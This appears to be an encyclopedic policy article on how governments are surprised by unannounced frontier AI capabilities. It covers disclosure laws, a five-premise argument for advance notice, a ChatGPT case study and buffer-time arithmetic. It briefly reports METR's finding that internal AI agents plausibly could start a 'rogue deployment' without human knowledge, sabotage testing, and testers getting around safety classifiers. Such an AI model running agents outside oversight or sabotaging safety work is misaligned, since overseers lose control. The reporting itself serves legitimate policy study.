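# Government policy surprise from unannounced frontier AI advances

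## What a policy surprise is, and the argument for advance notice

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build most of the world's frontier models in private. These are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability when they are built. Governments have several times learned of a new model's capabilities only when the company released or announced it, and ministries then had to decide what schools, employers or network operators should do about a product already in use. The best-known case is the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers and legislators have since proposed ways for governments to find out sooner. Much of the case for these proposals rests on the claim that earlier notice would have left governments better prepared.

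### From training to launch

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train a model on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with tests until it meets their specification. They then combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests. Next, they deploy the system inside the company, outside it or both. After launch, they monitor how people use the system and keep updating it.

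A developer learns what its model can do gradually during development. During pre-training, it has little more than a forecast. Firm test results come later, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements come increasingly from post-training, so early tests can understate what the finished model can do. Even the last tests before launch don't reliably predict real-world usefulness and risk. Earlier notice therefore gives officials more time, but the company can tell them less about the model.

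Internal deployment is the stage that matters most for surprise. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to exist first in that form. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. For a government trying to prepare, the important case is a model that the company uses but nobody outside has yet. Anthropic's staff, for example, widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later part of its development.

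Employees may also see capabilities that customers never will. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request and which companies keep for research, and notes that internal systems may have permission to read private code, write new code and start training runs. A public version of the same model, which refuses some requests and has narrower permissions, can look much weaker.

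Before launch, a developer may also invite outsiders to examine the model, which is called pre-deployment testing. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are the main government testers. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies unreleased versions of the classifiers that screen requests and answers. The testers found several ways to get around the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

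### What a government can see

Kwon and Casper note that once a product is on the market, officials can learn about it without the developer's help, through users' reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. An unreleased model produces none of these. Officials can read announcements of new data centres, but they cannot infer from a building's size what the model in it can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with two older industries in which the government gets information before the product reaches the public. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing.

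Bengio and colleagues likewise find that policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and use their most advanced models, especially those in internal use. Stix and colleagues concede that the same lack of information hampered their study. This agreement is some evidence, but nobody in this literature has measured what officials know. The researchers infer it from what companies publish and what the law requires them to report. A security agency with private briefings could know much more than the published record suggests.

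The law has begun to open a view. Kwon and Casper compared four American and European instruments as they stood in January 2026.

| Instrument | What officials can receive about a model still inside the company | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Confidential quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | The underlying test data; a register of the developers that the law covers |
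| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | The same quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of large developers | The underlying test data; a list of the models each developer runs |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level description of the developer's safety procedures; reports of serious incidents | The detailed report on a model, which falls due when the model goes on the market |
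| The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a federal bill of September 2025) | Code, training data and model weights, on request | Any signal that would tell them which company to ask |

Kwon and Casper call the problem in the last row circular because officials need information to establish that they have authority over a company, and they need the authority to get the information. The two state laws avoid part of this problem by making large developers report on a schedule, but both rely on the developer's own summary and provide no way to check it. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its models' abilities, but they think the temptation is weak because a written record would expose the company later. The risk of later exposure may deter lying, but it does little to help an official who needs accurate information before launch.

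The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, is the closest thing to a federal channel for advance notice. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models are covered, and the order rules out mandatory licences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order does not publicly define "covered frontier model". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finalised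 the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Outsiders will find it hard to establish whether the government had notice of models launched since then.

These channels also cover few subjects. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, and the federal order concerns hacking. A company could comply with all of them without telling anyone that its next model will be able to write a passable school essay or do a bookkeeper's job.

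Outsiders have had a much closer look once, in February and March 2026, when the evaluation group METR ran the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine the strongest models they had in-house and read those models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access unprecedented and says it included unpublished information about how the companies used the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. The exercise shows that companies can open their internal models to an examiner. But METR is not a government, the companies took part voluntarily, and the exercise examined the models' own misbehaviour rather than what schools or employers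 should prepare for.

Some researchers want to make this kind of access routine. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share the capabilities and test results of internal systems with relevant government agencies, and draw up emergency plans with them. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. One of their four priority questions is how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones. A truthful answer, given to the right ministry, would be advance notice, meaning information that a developer gives a government about a capability before releasing it.

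### Forms of policy surprise

A policy surprise happens when a government learns of a development too late to put the necessary policy response in place. The time needed to do so is the response time. A development can astonish officials without requiring a response, as when a model proves a famous theorem. A small improvement that officials find unremarkable can still cause a policy surprise if it makes a safeguard they rely on useless and they learn of it too late to put another measure in place.

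Capability surprise is surprise at what a model can do. For example, a passport office might check applicants' identities over live video because its staff believe that no software can imitate a moving face in real time. A company might then launch a model that does this from a single photograph.

In an adoption surprise, officials know about a capability but misjudge how fast or how widely people will use it. For example, court administrators may know that chatbots can draft small claims but not foresee that a free phone app will triple the number of claims within two months.

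Officials can also foresee an advance but misjudge when it will come. For example, an electricity regulator might assume that models will one day be able to break into an old type of control equipment, and schedule its replacement for 2034. A model could then break into the equipment in 2029.

A surprise about source occurs when a capability comes from a developer the government didn't expect. For example, a health ministry might have agreements with the two largest AI companies to report any model that can design a certain class of toxin. A small foreign firm with no such agreement could then release such a model for anyone to download.

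Notice from a developer helps most with surprises about capability and timing. It helps less with adoption, since before launch the company can only guess how many people will want the product and what they will do with it. It doesn't help with a developer that never agreed to give notice. The Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, used "capability surprise" more broadly, to cover laboratory breakthroughs, rapid fielding of known technology and new uses of existing tools. That breadth makes sense for military planning, but it obscures a difference that is important for advance notice, because a laboratory knows about its own breakthrough, while a new use may not occur to anyone until a customer tries it.

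The same event can also surprise one ministry and not another. Suppose a company launches a speech translator as good as a court interpreter. The defence ministry tested a prototype under contract a year earlier and has rewritten its field manuals. The justice ministry employs three thousand interpreters and has just signed a five-year agreement with their union. It learns about the translator from the newspaper, so the fact that another part of the government knew doesn't help it.

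Real channels have the same property. Executive Order 14409 assigns the design of its framework to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which consult the Commerce Department, among others. The order doesn't name the Department of Education or the Department of Labor. Information also travels outside official reporting lines. Staff of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the Commerce Department's AI centre, now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

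### Not knowing, not believing, not acting

An unprepared government looks much the same from outside whatever the cause. The passport office might have continued its video checks because nobody had told it about the new model. Or a developer might have told it, but the director mistook the message for a sales pitch, or believed it but put the request for new equipment into next year's budget.

Notice solves only the first of these problems. A sceptical director also needs evidence, perhaps a demonstration using her own face, while one who believes the warning but waits needs money, authority or a plan. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings of war, ask why policymakers accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others, and they treat the problem as one of persuasion. The failure to act in time on a warning that officials received is usually called the warning-response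 gap.

The Defense Science Board thought this gap was the more common problem. After reviewing cases from the previous century, it concluded that true surprise is rare, because post-mortems almost always find someone whose warning went unheeded. That finding should be discounted somewhat, because investigators who know what happened can search the files for the one memo that predicted it, and they have less reason to count the memos that predicted things that never happened. The Board partly allowed for this by separating "known" surprises, where the evidence was clear and the country failed to prepare, from "surprising" ones, where the clue lay among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities and nobody could have pursued them all. In the "surprising" cases, the government has the information but can't use it.

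Inaction is sometimes reasonable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof leave people exposed. An official who thinks a warning has a one-in-five chance of being right may reasonably decline to rebuild a passport system in response.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for advance notice is a claim about what would have happened if the government had been notified earlier. It has to be made separately for each case and each protective measure, and it depends on five premises.

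1. The government did not know. The officials who could have taken the measure lacked the information, whatever other parts of the state had heard.
2. The developer knew something specific that it could have told. "Our next model will be much better" is not enough. The message has to point towards a particular measure.
3. Lead time plus any adaptation buffer was long enough. Lead time runs from the notice to the launch. The adaptation buffer is the interval between the first developer reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available, and it helps only where harm waits for the wider spread. Whatever time the two leave for preparation has to cover the response time.
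4. A useful measure existed that needed the time. It had to reduce the harm, and it had to be something officials could not have done just as well after launch.
5. Officials would have taken it. They would have believed the notice, had the power and the money to act on it, and chosen to do so.

If all five premises hold, advance notice would have left the government better prepared. If any one fails, notice would have changed nothing for that measure, however strong the other four are. In the passport office example, a letter from the developer would have added nothing if the office's own security staff had already seen the face-imitating model at a trade fair and briefed the director. If the developer had never tried the model on live video, it would have had nothing to report. If the letter arrives three weeks before launch, criminals can use the model from the first day, and in-person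 checks take five months to set up, the office is still exposed when the fraud begins. If no check of any kind can expose the fake, even five years' notice would not help, and if the office can switch off video applications in an afternoon, it can do so on launch day without notice. And if the minister would have refused to pay for in-person checks, the letter would have had no effect.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, which makes it weaker than it seems. Someone who gives the first premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, and each later premise 90 per cent if the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of about 59 per cent (0.9 to the fifth power). At 80 per cent for each premise, the chance falls to about 33 per cent, so at least one premise is probably false.

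If a premise fails for one measure, however, the argument may still hold for a more modest one. Three weeks is too short to set up in-person checks across a country, but it may be enough to brief the staff and hold back the riskiest applications. Whether the premises hold can also change over time. A ministry that expects regular notices has a reason to draw up plans in advance, which shortens its response time, and a developer whose first two warnings proved accurate will find it easier to get officials to listen to the third. So a standing arrangement might be worth having even if a single notice to an unprepared ministry would have achieved nothing in the past. This claim differs from the one usually made about past surprises and needs its own evidence.

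## ChatGPT in November 2022: who knew what, and when

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could type a question or instruction in plain English and get back a fluent answer, an essay or computer code. Two premises of the argument for advance notice are that officials lack the relevant information and that the developer has something specific to tell them. Both need qualification in this case, because much of the information was already public and OpenAI did not know the most important fact, how many people would want the product.

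### What was already public

The technology inside ChatGPT was not new. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Customers used it through a paid application programming interface (API), which let their own software send text to the model and receive its reply. In January 2022 OpenAI added InstructGPT, a version tuned to follow instructions, and later that year it released more of the GPT-3.5 family, from which it made ChatGPT.

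In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT and explained how it had turned a GPT-3.5 model into a chatbot. Human trainers first wrote conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to score answers roughly as the trainers would, and used the scores to train the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. The company had used the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on InstructGPT.

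In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ much in raw ability on standard tests. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. OpenAI had added a model that could hold a conversation and was better at interpreting what the user meant, on a free page that needed no programming.

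A ministry with one competent programmer could therefore have asked an OpenAI model for a school essay in the spring of 2022. But it could not have known that the company was privately testing a chat version, or that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

### Thirteen days' preparation

OpenAI nearly didn't launch ChatGPT. Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison 2025) that chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields, then revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told CNBC that executives spent an entire meeting, weeks before the launch, discussing whether to release it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev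 Day*.

OpenAI staff got the order in mid-November and launched ChatGPT thirteen days later, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times report from February 2023 reprinted in Khaleej Times. Some executives worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought releasing an older model would bring in useful feedback for GPT-4.

Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. Executives presented ChatGPT to staff as a "low-key research preview", and Brockman later said the team expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4 (Teo, *ChatGPT just turned one*). Some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its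 first week. The highest guess was 100,000 (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison 2023), but it had a million users within five days. Estimates of its reach after two months range from 30 million users, according to two people with knowledge of the numbers who spoke to the New York Times, to more than 100 million website visitors, according to an outside firm.

OpenAI staff later said they had not foreseen the scale of ChatGPT's success, and the evidence from the time supports them. On launch day Altman described the product as "an early demo". The service then ran short of computing power and went down often, which is hard to reconcile with a secret expectation of tens of millions of users. The team had expected some interest. Schulman thought the chatbot would gain a following, and his colleague Liam Fedus said that a private trial had given the team some confidence that people would enjoy it.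 Staff did have some reason to claim surprise, particularly when critics were calling them reckless, and OpenAI did manage appearances after the launch. In December, Altman asked Brockman to delete a tweet about reaching two million users.

To review the product's risks, OpenAI had staff and outside groups try to make the model misbehave, and it gave trusted users early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 also produced all the bad outputs they found, so the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk. As she and Schulman described it, the review compared the new model's answers with those of its predecessors. That comparison would not have detected a problem like homework cheating, which grows as more pupils get access, even if the answers are no worse than before.

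Some of OpenAI's own directors may not have known about the launch in advance. Fortune (2024) quoted Helen Toner, who sat on the board until its failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." This cannot be true of the whole board, because Altman and Brockman were both members. As a claim about the outside directors, it rests on the word of Toner, who had fallen out with Altman and accused him of withholding information for years. It is still plausible, because The Atlantic reported that many employees who did not work on the launch, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. It is less clear whether Altman hid the launch from the directors or thought it too minor to mention. If OpenAI did not tell its outside directors, it is unlikely to have told education ministries.

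### What officials had heard before the launch

No published account shows that OpenAI told any government about ChatGPT before 30 November 2022. A private conversation is possible but unlikely, because the company launched only thirteen days after the order and thought it was releasing a demo.

Officials in Brussels had nonetheless been arguing about such systems for months. In April 2022, two committees of the European Parliament proposed an amendment to the EU's draft AI Act that would have classed as high-risk any system whose text a reader would mistake for a person's. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June, and the company sent them a seven-page white paper in September, according to documents that TIME obtained under freedom-of-information rules (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

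The white paper is the closest thing to a pre-launch briefing that has come to light. In it, OpenAI described GPT-3, the image generator DALL·E and the code-writing system Codex, but left out any chat product and GPT-4, which had finished training the month before. The company discussed how its models could help test writers draft questions, but did not mention that students might use them to write answers. It also expressed confidence that users would know they were dealing with an AI. That was probably right, but a teacher marking an essay would not necessarily know that a student had used one. OpenAI was arguing against heavier regulation and answering a request about how it deployed systems like GPT-3, so it had little reason to volunteer more.

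By 24 October 2022, the US administration had prepared an unofficial paper opposing risk-management duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI, arguing in part that suppliers may not see how customers use their systems, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Some members of Congress had already seen a demonstration of DALL·E in 2021, when OpenAI sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show it to them. Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, had given tutorials on AI in Washington for years, usually to a handful of aides, according to a late-2023 report in the Deccan Herald.

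The same report describes EU policymakers as "blindsided" by ChatGPT, which seems inconsistent with the amendments of 2022. The description refers mainly to the original draft law of April 2021, which did not mention this type of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advised the Commission, had sent twenty pages of comments on a draft, and he told the reporters that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. Dragoș Tudorache, a lead negotiator for the Parliament, argued before the launch that the law must cover general-purpose models, but still said afterwards that ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot". Most likely, a few specialists had considered text generators as a legal category, while most of their colleagues had not thought about them at all.

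A small group of technology officials already knew what language models could do, but the government did not know about the chat product or GPT-4's abilities. The public record contains almost nothing about what the ministries responsible for schools and jobs knew. They may have known nothing, but information about what language models could do was available to them without OpenAI's help.

### How governments reacted

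The best documentary evidence of an official reaction comes from Australia. Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023) drew on emails the outlet obtained under freedom of information. In February 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sent its minister, Ed Husic, a briefing marked "Urgent" that called for a "rapid response" on ChatGPT. The department attributed the urgency to growing community awareness and press coverage of job security and academic cheating, which suggests officials were reacting to what the public had noticed. When the article appeared later that year, the government was still working out how to regulate the technology.

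In the United States, OpenAI gave lawmakers much of their early instruction on ChatGPT. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) reported that Altman began visiting Washington within weeks of the launch and showed ChatGPT to more than 20 lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol. Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023) reported that in late January 2023 he was explaining its uses and limits to legislators and correcting misconceptions about it. He was still giving demonstrations in mid-May, although the public had been able to use ChatGPT for five and a half months. At a dinner that month with 60 members of the House, he asked it for a bill naming a post office after Representative Ted Lieu, and the result raised eyebrows.

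President Biden's science advisers met him in early April 2023 to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI (Ambrose, 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*). That spring his chief science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, sat with him while he tried ChatGPT. He asked it about a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, then had it explain the case to a first-grader. Prabhakar later told Wired, in an account that Quartz summarised, that Biden already knew of the technology but said, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." The anecdote comes from one friendly witness, but if a president who had heard about the technology was still surprised to see it work, a written notice describing it before the launch might not have made much impression.

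On 4 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. Bose and Shepardson reported in *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* that, according to an official, Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT" by then. Harris told the executives that they had a legal responsibility to make their products safe. The administration announced $140 million for seven research institutes, promised guidance on federal agencies' use of AI, and said that leading developers would put their systems through a public evaluation. These measures were general, and none would have helped schools or employers during the previous winter.

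Italy took the most forceful step. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI closed the service there until late April. The Garante questioned OpenAI's legal basis for training models on personal data, objected that nothing kept young children off the site, and cited a leak of users' data earlier in March. It could act quickly because it was using powers it already had. Advance notice of ChatGPT's capabilities would probably have made little difference here. Nobody could have given notice of the leak, and the complaint about training data applied equally to GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling for more than two years without an Italian ban. By March 2023 large numbers of people were using ChatGPT, which gave the regulator a reason to investigate.

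### What OpenAI could have said in October 2022

Suppose OpenAI had sent education and employment ministries an honest account of its work in October 2022. It could have told them that the models it already sold wrote passable essays and simple code and sometimes made up facts, all of which was public. It could have added that outsiders were testing a chat version and liked it, but then it would have had to say that it had set the chatbot aside or was about to. After reading this, an official would have had less reason to prepare for a chatbot than before.

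A briefing on GPT-4 would have been more useful to a government than one on ChatGPT. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023. It eventually engaged more than 50, from fields including education, law, economics, biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI was evidently willing to show the model to selected outsiders, so secrecy alone would not have prevented it from briefing a government.

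By October 2022, officials could have learned how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on a bar exam. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, reports that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI has not said whether it had run the exam by October, but it could have. The model that existed in August should have scored about as well as the one released in March 2023, because OpenAI found that the later rounds of human feedback did not improve exam results.

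Exam scores might have falsely reassured English teachers. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, noted that GPT-4 got top marks on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary students take, in subjects from mathematics to art history, but did badly on the two English exams. An English teacher shown those results in October could have concluded that essays were safe for another year. A demonstration with real homework would have been a better guide.

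OpenAI also planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it, according to the New York Times report in Khaleej Times. An honest briefing could have said that within months the public would have a chatbot that wrote good essays and solved hard programming problems. That forecast would have been wrong about which model came first and slightly late on the date, but it would still have given schools and employers a rough idea of what to prepare for, which is all the second premise requires.

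If an official had asked how many people would use the chatbot, OpenAI's most optimistic answer, judging by the staff's bets, would probably have been about 100,000 worldwide in the first week. A ministry responsible for several million pupils could reasonably have given such a letter low priority. An honest briefing might therefore have done some harm, because the developer would have endorsed an estimate that was at least ten times too low.

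Agarwal's explanation of the misjudgment suggests that it could happen again. She told Heaven that people who work on these models all the time forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. By November 2022, OpenAI's employees already had a far better model internally, and some of them thought a chatbot built on older technology might seem boring. A developer that decides what to report by comparing each product with its newest internal model will tend to leave out products unlike anything the public has seen.

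After mid-November, OpenAI could have given officials a much more specific warning, because it had a launch date and a product to show them. But the warning would have come less than two weeks before the launch, and it would still have included the same low estimate of demand.

### Capability or adoption

People who followed the field, including OpenAI's own staff, were surprised mainly by ChatGPT's adoption. They knew roughly what the models could do, but they did not expect a million people to sign up in five days. Adoption and ability are not entirely separate, since ease of use depends partly on ability. Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had a large positive effect, which the team had not fully appreciated. But this was a modest technical step compared with the change in the number of users.

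Most ministers had never tried GPT-3, so the capability was also new to them. That does not mean private notice would have helped, because GPT-3 had been on sale since 2020 and officials had lacked a reason to look at it. A direct approach from the company might have given them a reason, but Clark's experience gives some grounds for doubt. His tutorials drew a few aides before ChatGPT and packed rooms afterwards, and the arrival of a popular product explains the difference better than any change in his message. He might have drawn more people earlier if he had been able to show unreleased models, but there is no way to tell.

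GPT-4's name and approximate timing were known before its launch. Kahn wrote that ChatGPT took almost everyone by surprise, whereas people in the field had known for at least a year that OpenAI was working on GPT-4. By January 2023 the rumours had grown so large that Altman said people were "begging to be disappointed". That month he previewed the model at an off-the-record breakfast with members of Congress, so at least some legislators had notice two months before its launch. Its performance remained private until March, although OpenAI had that information and could have shared it. The argument for advance notice is therefore stronger for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT is the usual example.

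By 2026, OpenAI was consulting the US government about new models before their release. In June it showed officials its GPT-5.6 models and, at their request, first released them only to a small group of trusted partners, according to Combs (2026), *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. In September it was taking part in a voluntary federal review of its forthcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). But the federal framework selects models by their hacking ability, so if it had existed in 2022, it would probably not have led to a review of ChatGPT or GPT-4. Models related to the one behind ChatGPT had already been on the market for months, and OpenAI judged even GPT-4's cyber capabilities to be "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models.

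## How much warning developers could give, and how long responses take

OpenAI launched ChatGPT thirteen days after ordering its staff to do so, but it held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. A government could easily write advice for teachers in seven months, but most laws take much longer to pass. So the third premise of the argument for advance notice, which concerns time, has to be checked separately for each protective measure.

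### When a measure can be ready

Suppose a developer tells a ministry about a capability N days before launch, and the capability becomes widely available B days after launch. A measure with a response time of R days can be ready when the capability spreads only if

N + B ≥ R

If the ministry starts work when the notice arrives, it has N + B days in total. N is the lead time, and B is the number of days left in the adaptation buffer at launch. B excludes buffer days before launch because the lead time may already include them.

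Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe nearly the same condition when they write that measures against catastrophic capabilities depend on the time between a developer's disclosure to governments and the capability's spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They credit the point to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who measure from the developer's discovery of the capability instead. Earlier notice can give governments at most the extra time between discovery and disclosure, when the company knows about the capability and the government doesn't.

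Notice changes the outcome only when the response time (R) is longer than the buffer (B) but no longer than the notice and buffer combined (N + B). If R is no longer than B, the ministry can start on launch day and still finish in time. If R is longer than N + B, it will finish late even with notice. With 42 days' notice and a 150-day buffer, notice makes the difference only for measures that take 151 to 192 days.

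N days' notice still lets slower measures finish N days sooner. Cutting exposure by six weeks is useful against a steady stream of fraud, but it may prevent nothing if attackers strike as soon as they get the tool.

### How long the buffer lasts

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She proposes that they use the time before it spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen their defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged such adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), defining it as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion.

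Toner starts the buffer when experts can clearly forecast a capability, possibly before any model has it, so the buffer can include the whole lead time. In Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with her (*Helen Toner*), the buffer instead starts when someone first demonstrates the capability. Under either definition, forecasts and company tests matter because defenders can learn from them what to prepare for.

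Pilz and colleagues explain why costs fall. A developer spends an amount *i* on training. Hardware prices determine how much computation the money buys, f_h(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance *p* that this computation yields:

*p* = f_a(f_h(*i*))

As both functions improve over time, the same performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The paper calls this the access effect. Developers can also get better performance for the same budget, so the largest spenders tend to stay ahead and encounter new dangers first.

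By their figures, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of that result by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or tenfold in about 22 months. The cost of training language models may have fallen at a similar rate. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

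At that rate, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need more than three and a half years to train an equivalent model. In practice it can often download one much sooner. Some well-funded companies, several of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, which let others run and modify the models. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copies. The buffer can therefore end as soon as one of these companies catches up with the leader.

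The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this delay for hacking skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short security tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attacks. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but well behind the best closed American models.

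The research group Epoch AI has measured lags similar to those AISI found. Its *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. On a broader index of ability, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

These averages may not hold after a large jump, and AISI warns against using its figures to predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model whose Chinese developer was about to publish the weights. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, there was still no downloadable model with comparable skills.

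Customers of closed models waited only sixteen days for a model with cyber skills similar to Mythos Preview's. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tests, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*. The launch ended Anthropic's control over who could get these skills, though it did not give everyone unrestricted use of them, because a closed model's developer can monitor customers and ban them. Whether a company can keep a promise to give a government a long buffer therefore depends partly on its competitors.

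B is close to zero when the first developer releases a capability to everyone at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's chat interface, or publishes the weights at launch. Lead time then has to cover the whole response. Toner also raises the possibility that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, in which case there may be no launch to give notice of.

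### How much notice developers could have given

A developer can give specific warning only of what it has discovered, so the period of testing and internal use before launch roughly indicates how much notice it could give. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an early version became available to staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

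Outside testers usually get less time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, AISI spent three working days testing whether that model would sabotage AI safety research. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists other published testing periods. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the originals. According to Financial Times reporting relayed by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026.

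Leading labs also release frontier models more often than before. According to an unnamed tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between a leading lab's frontier models was 49 days in the first months of 2026, compared with about 170 days in 2023.

| Interval | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: order to staff until launch | 13 days | The New York Times |
| GPT-4: end of training (reported as August 2022) until launch on 14 March 2023 | about 7 months | OpenAI; Epoch AI for the launch date |
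| Mythos Preview: first internal use until announcement | 42 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025): AISI's first access until launch | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025): AISI's testing | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): AISI's testing | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026): AISI's access before launch | none | Ticong |
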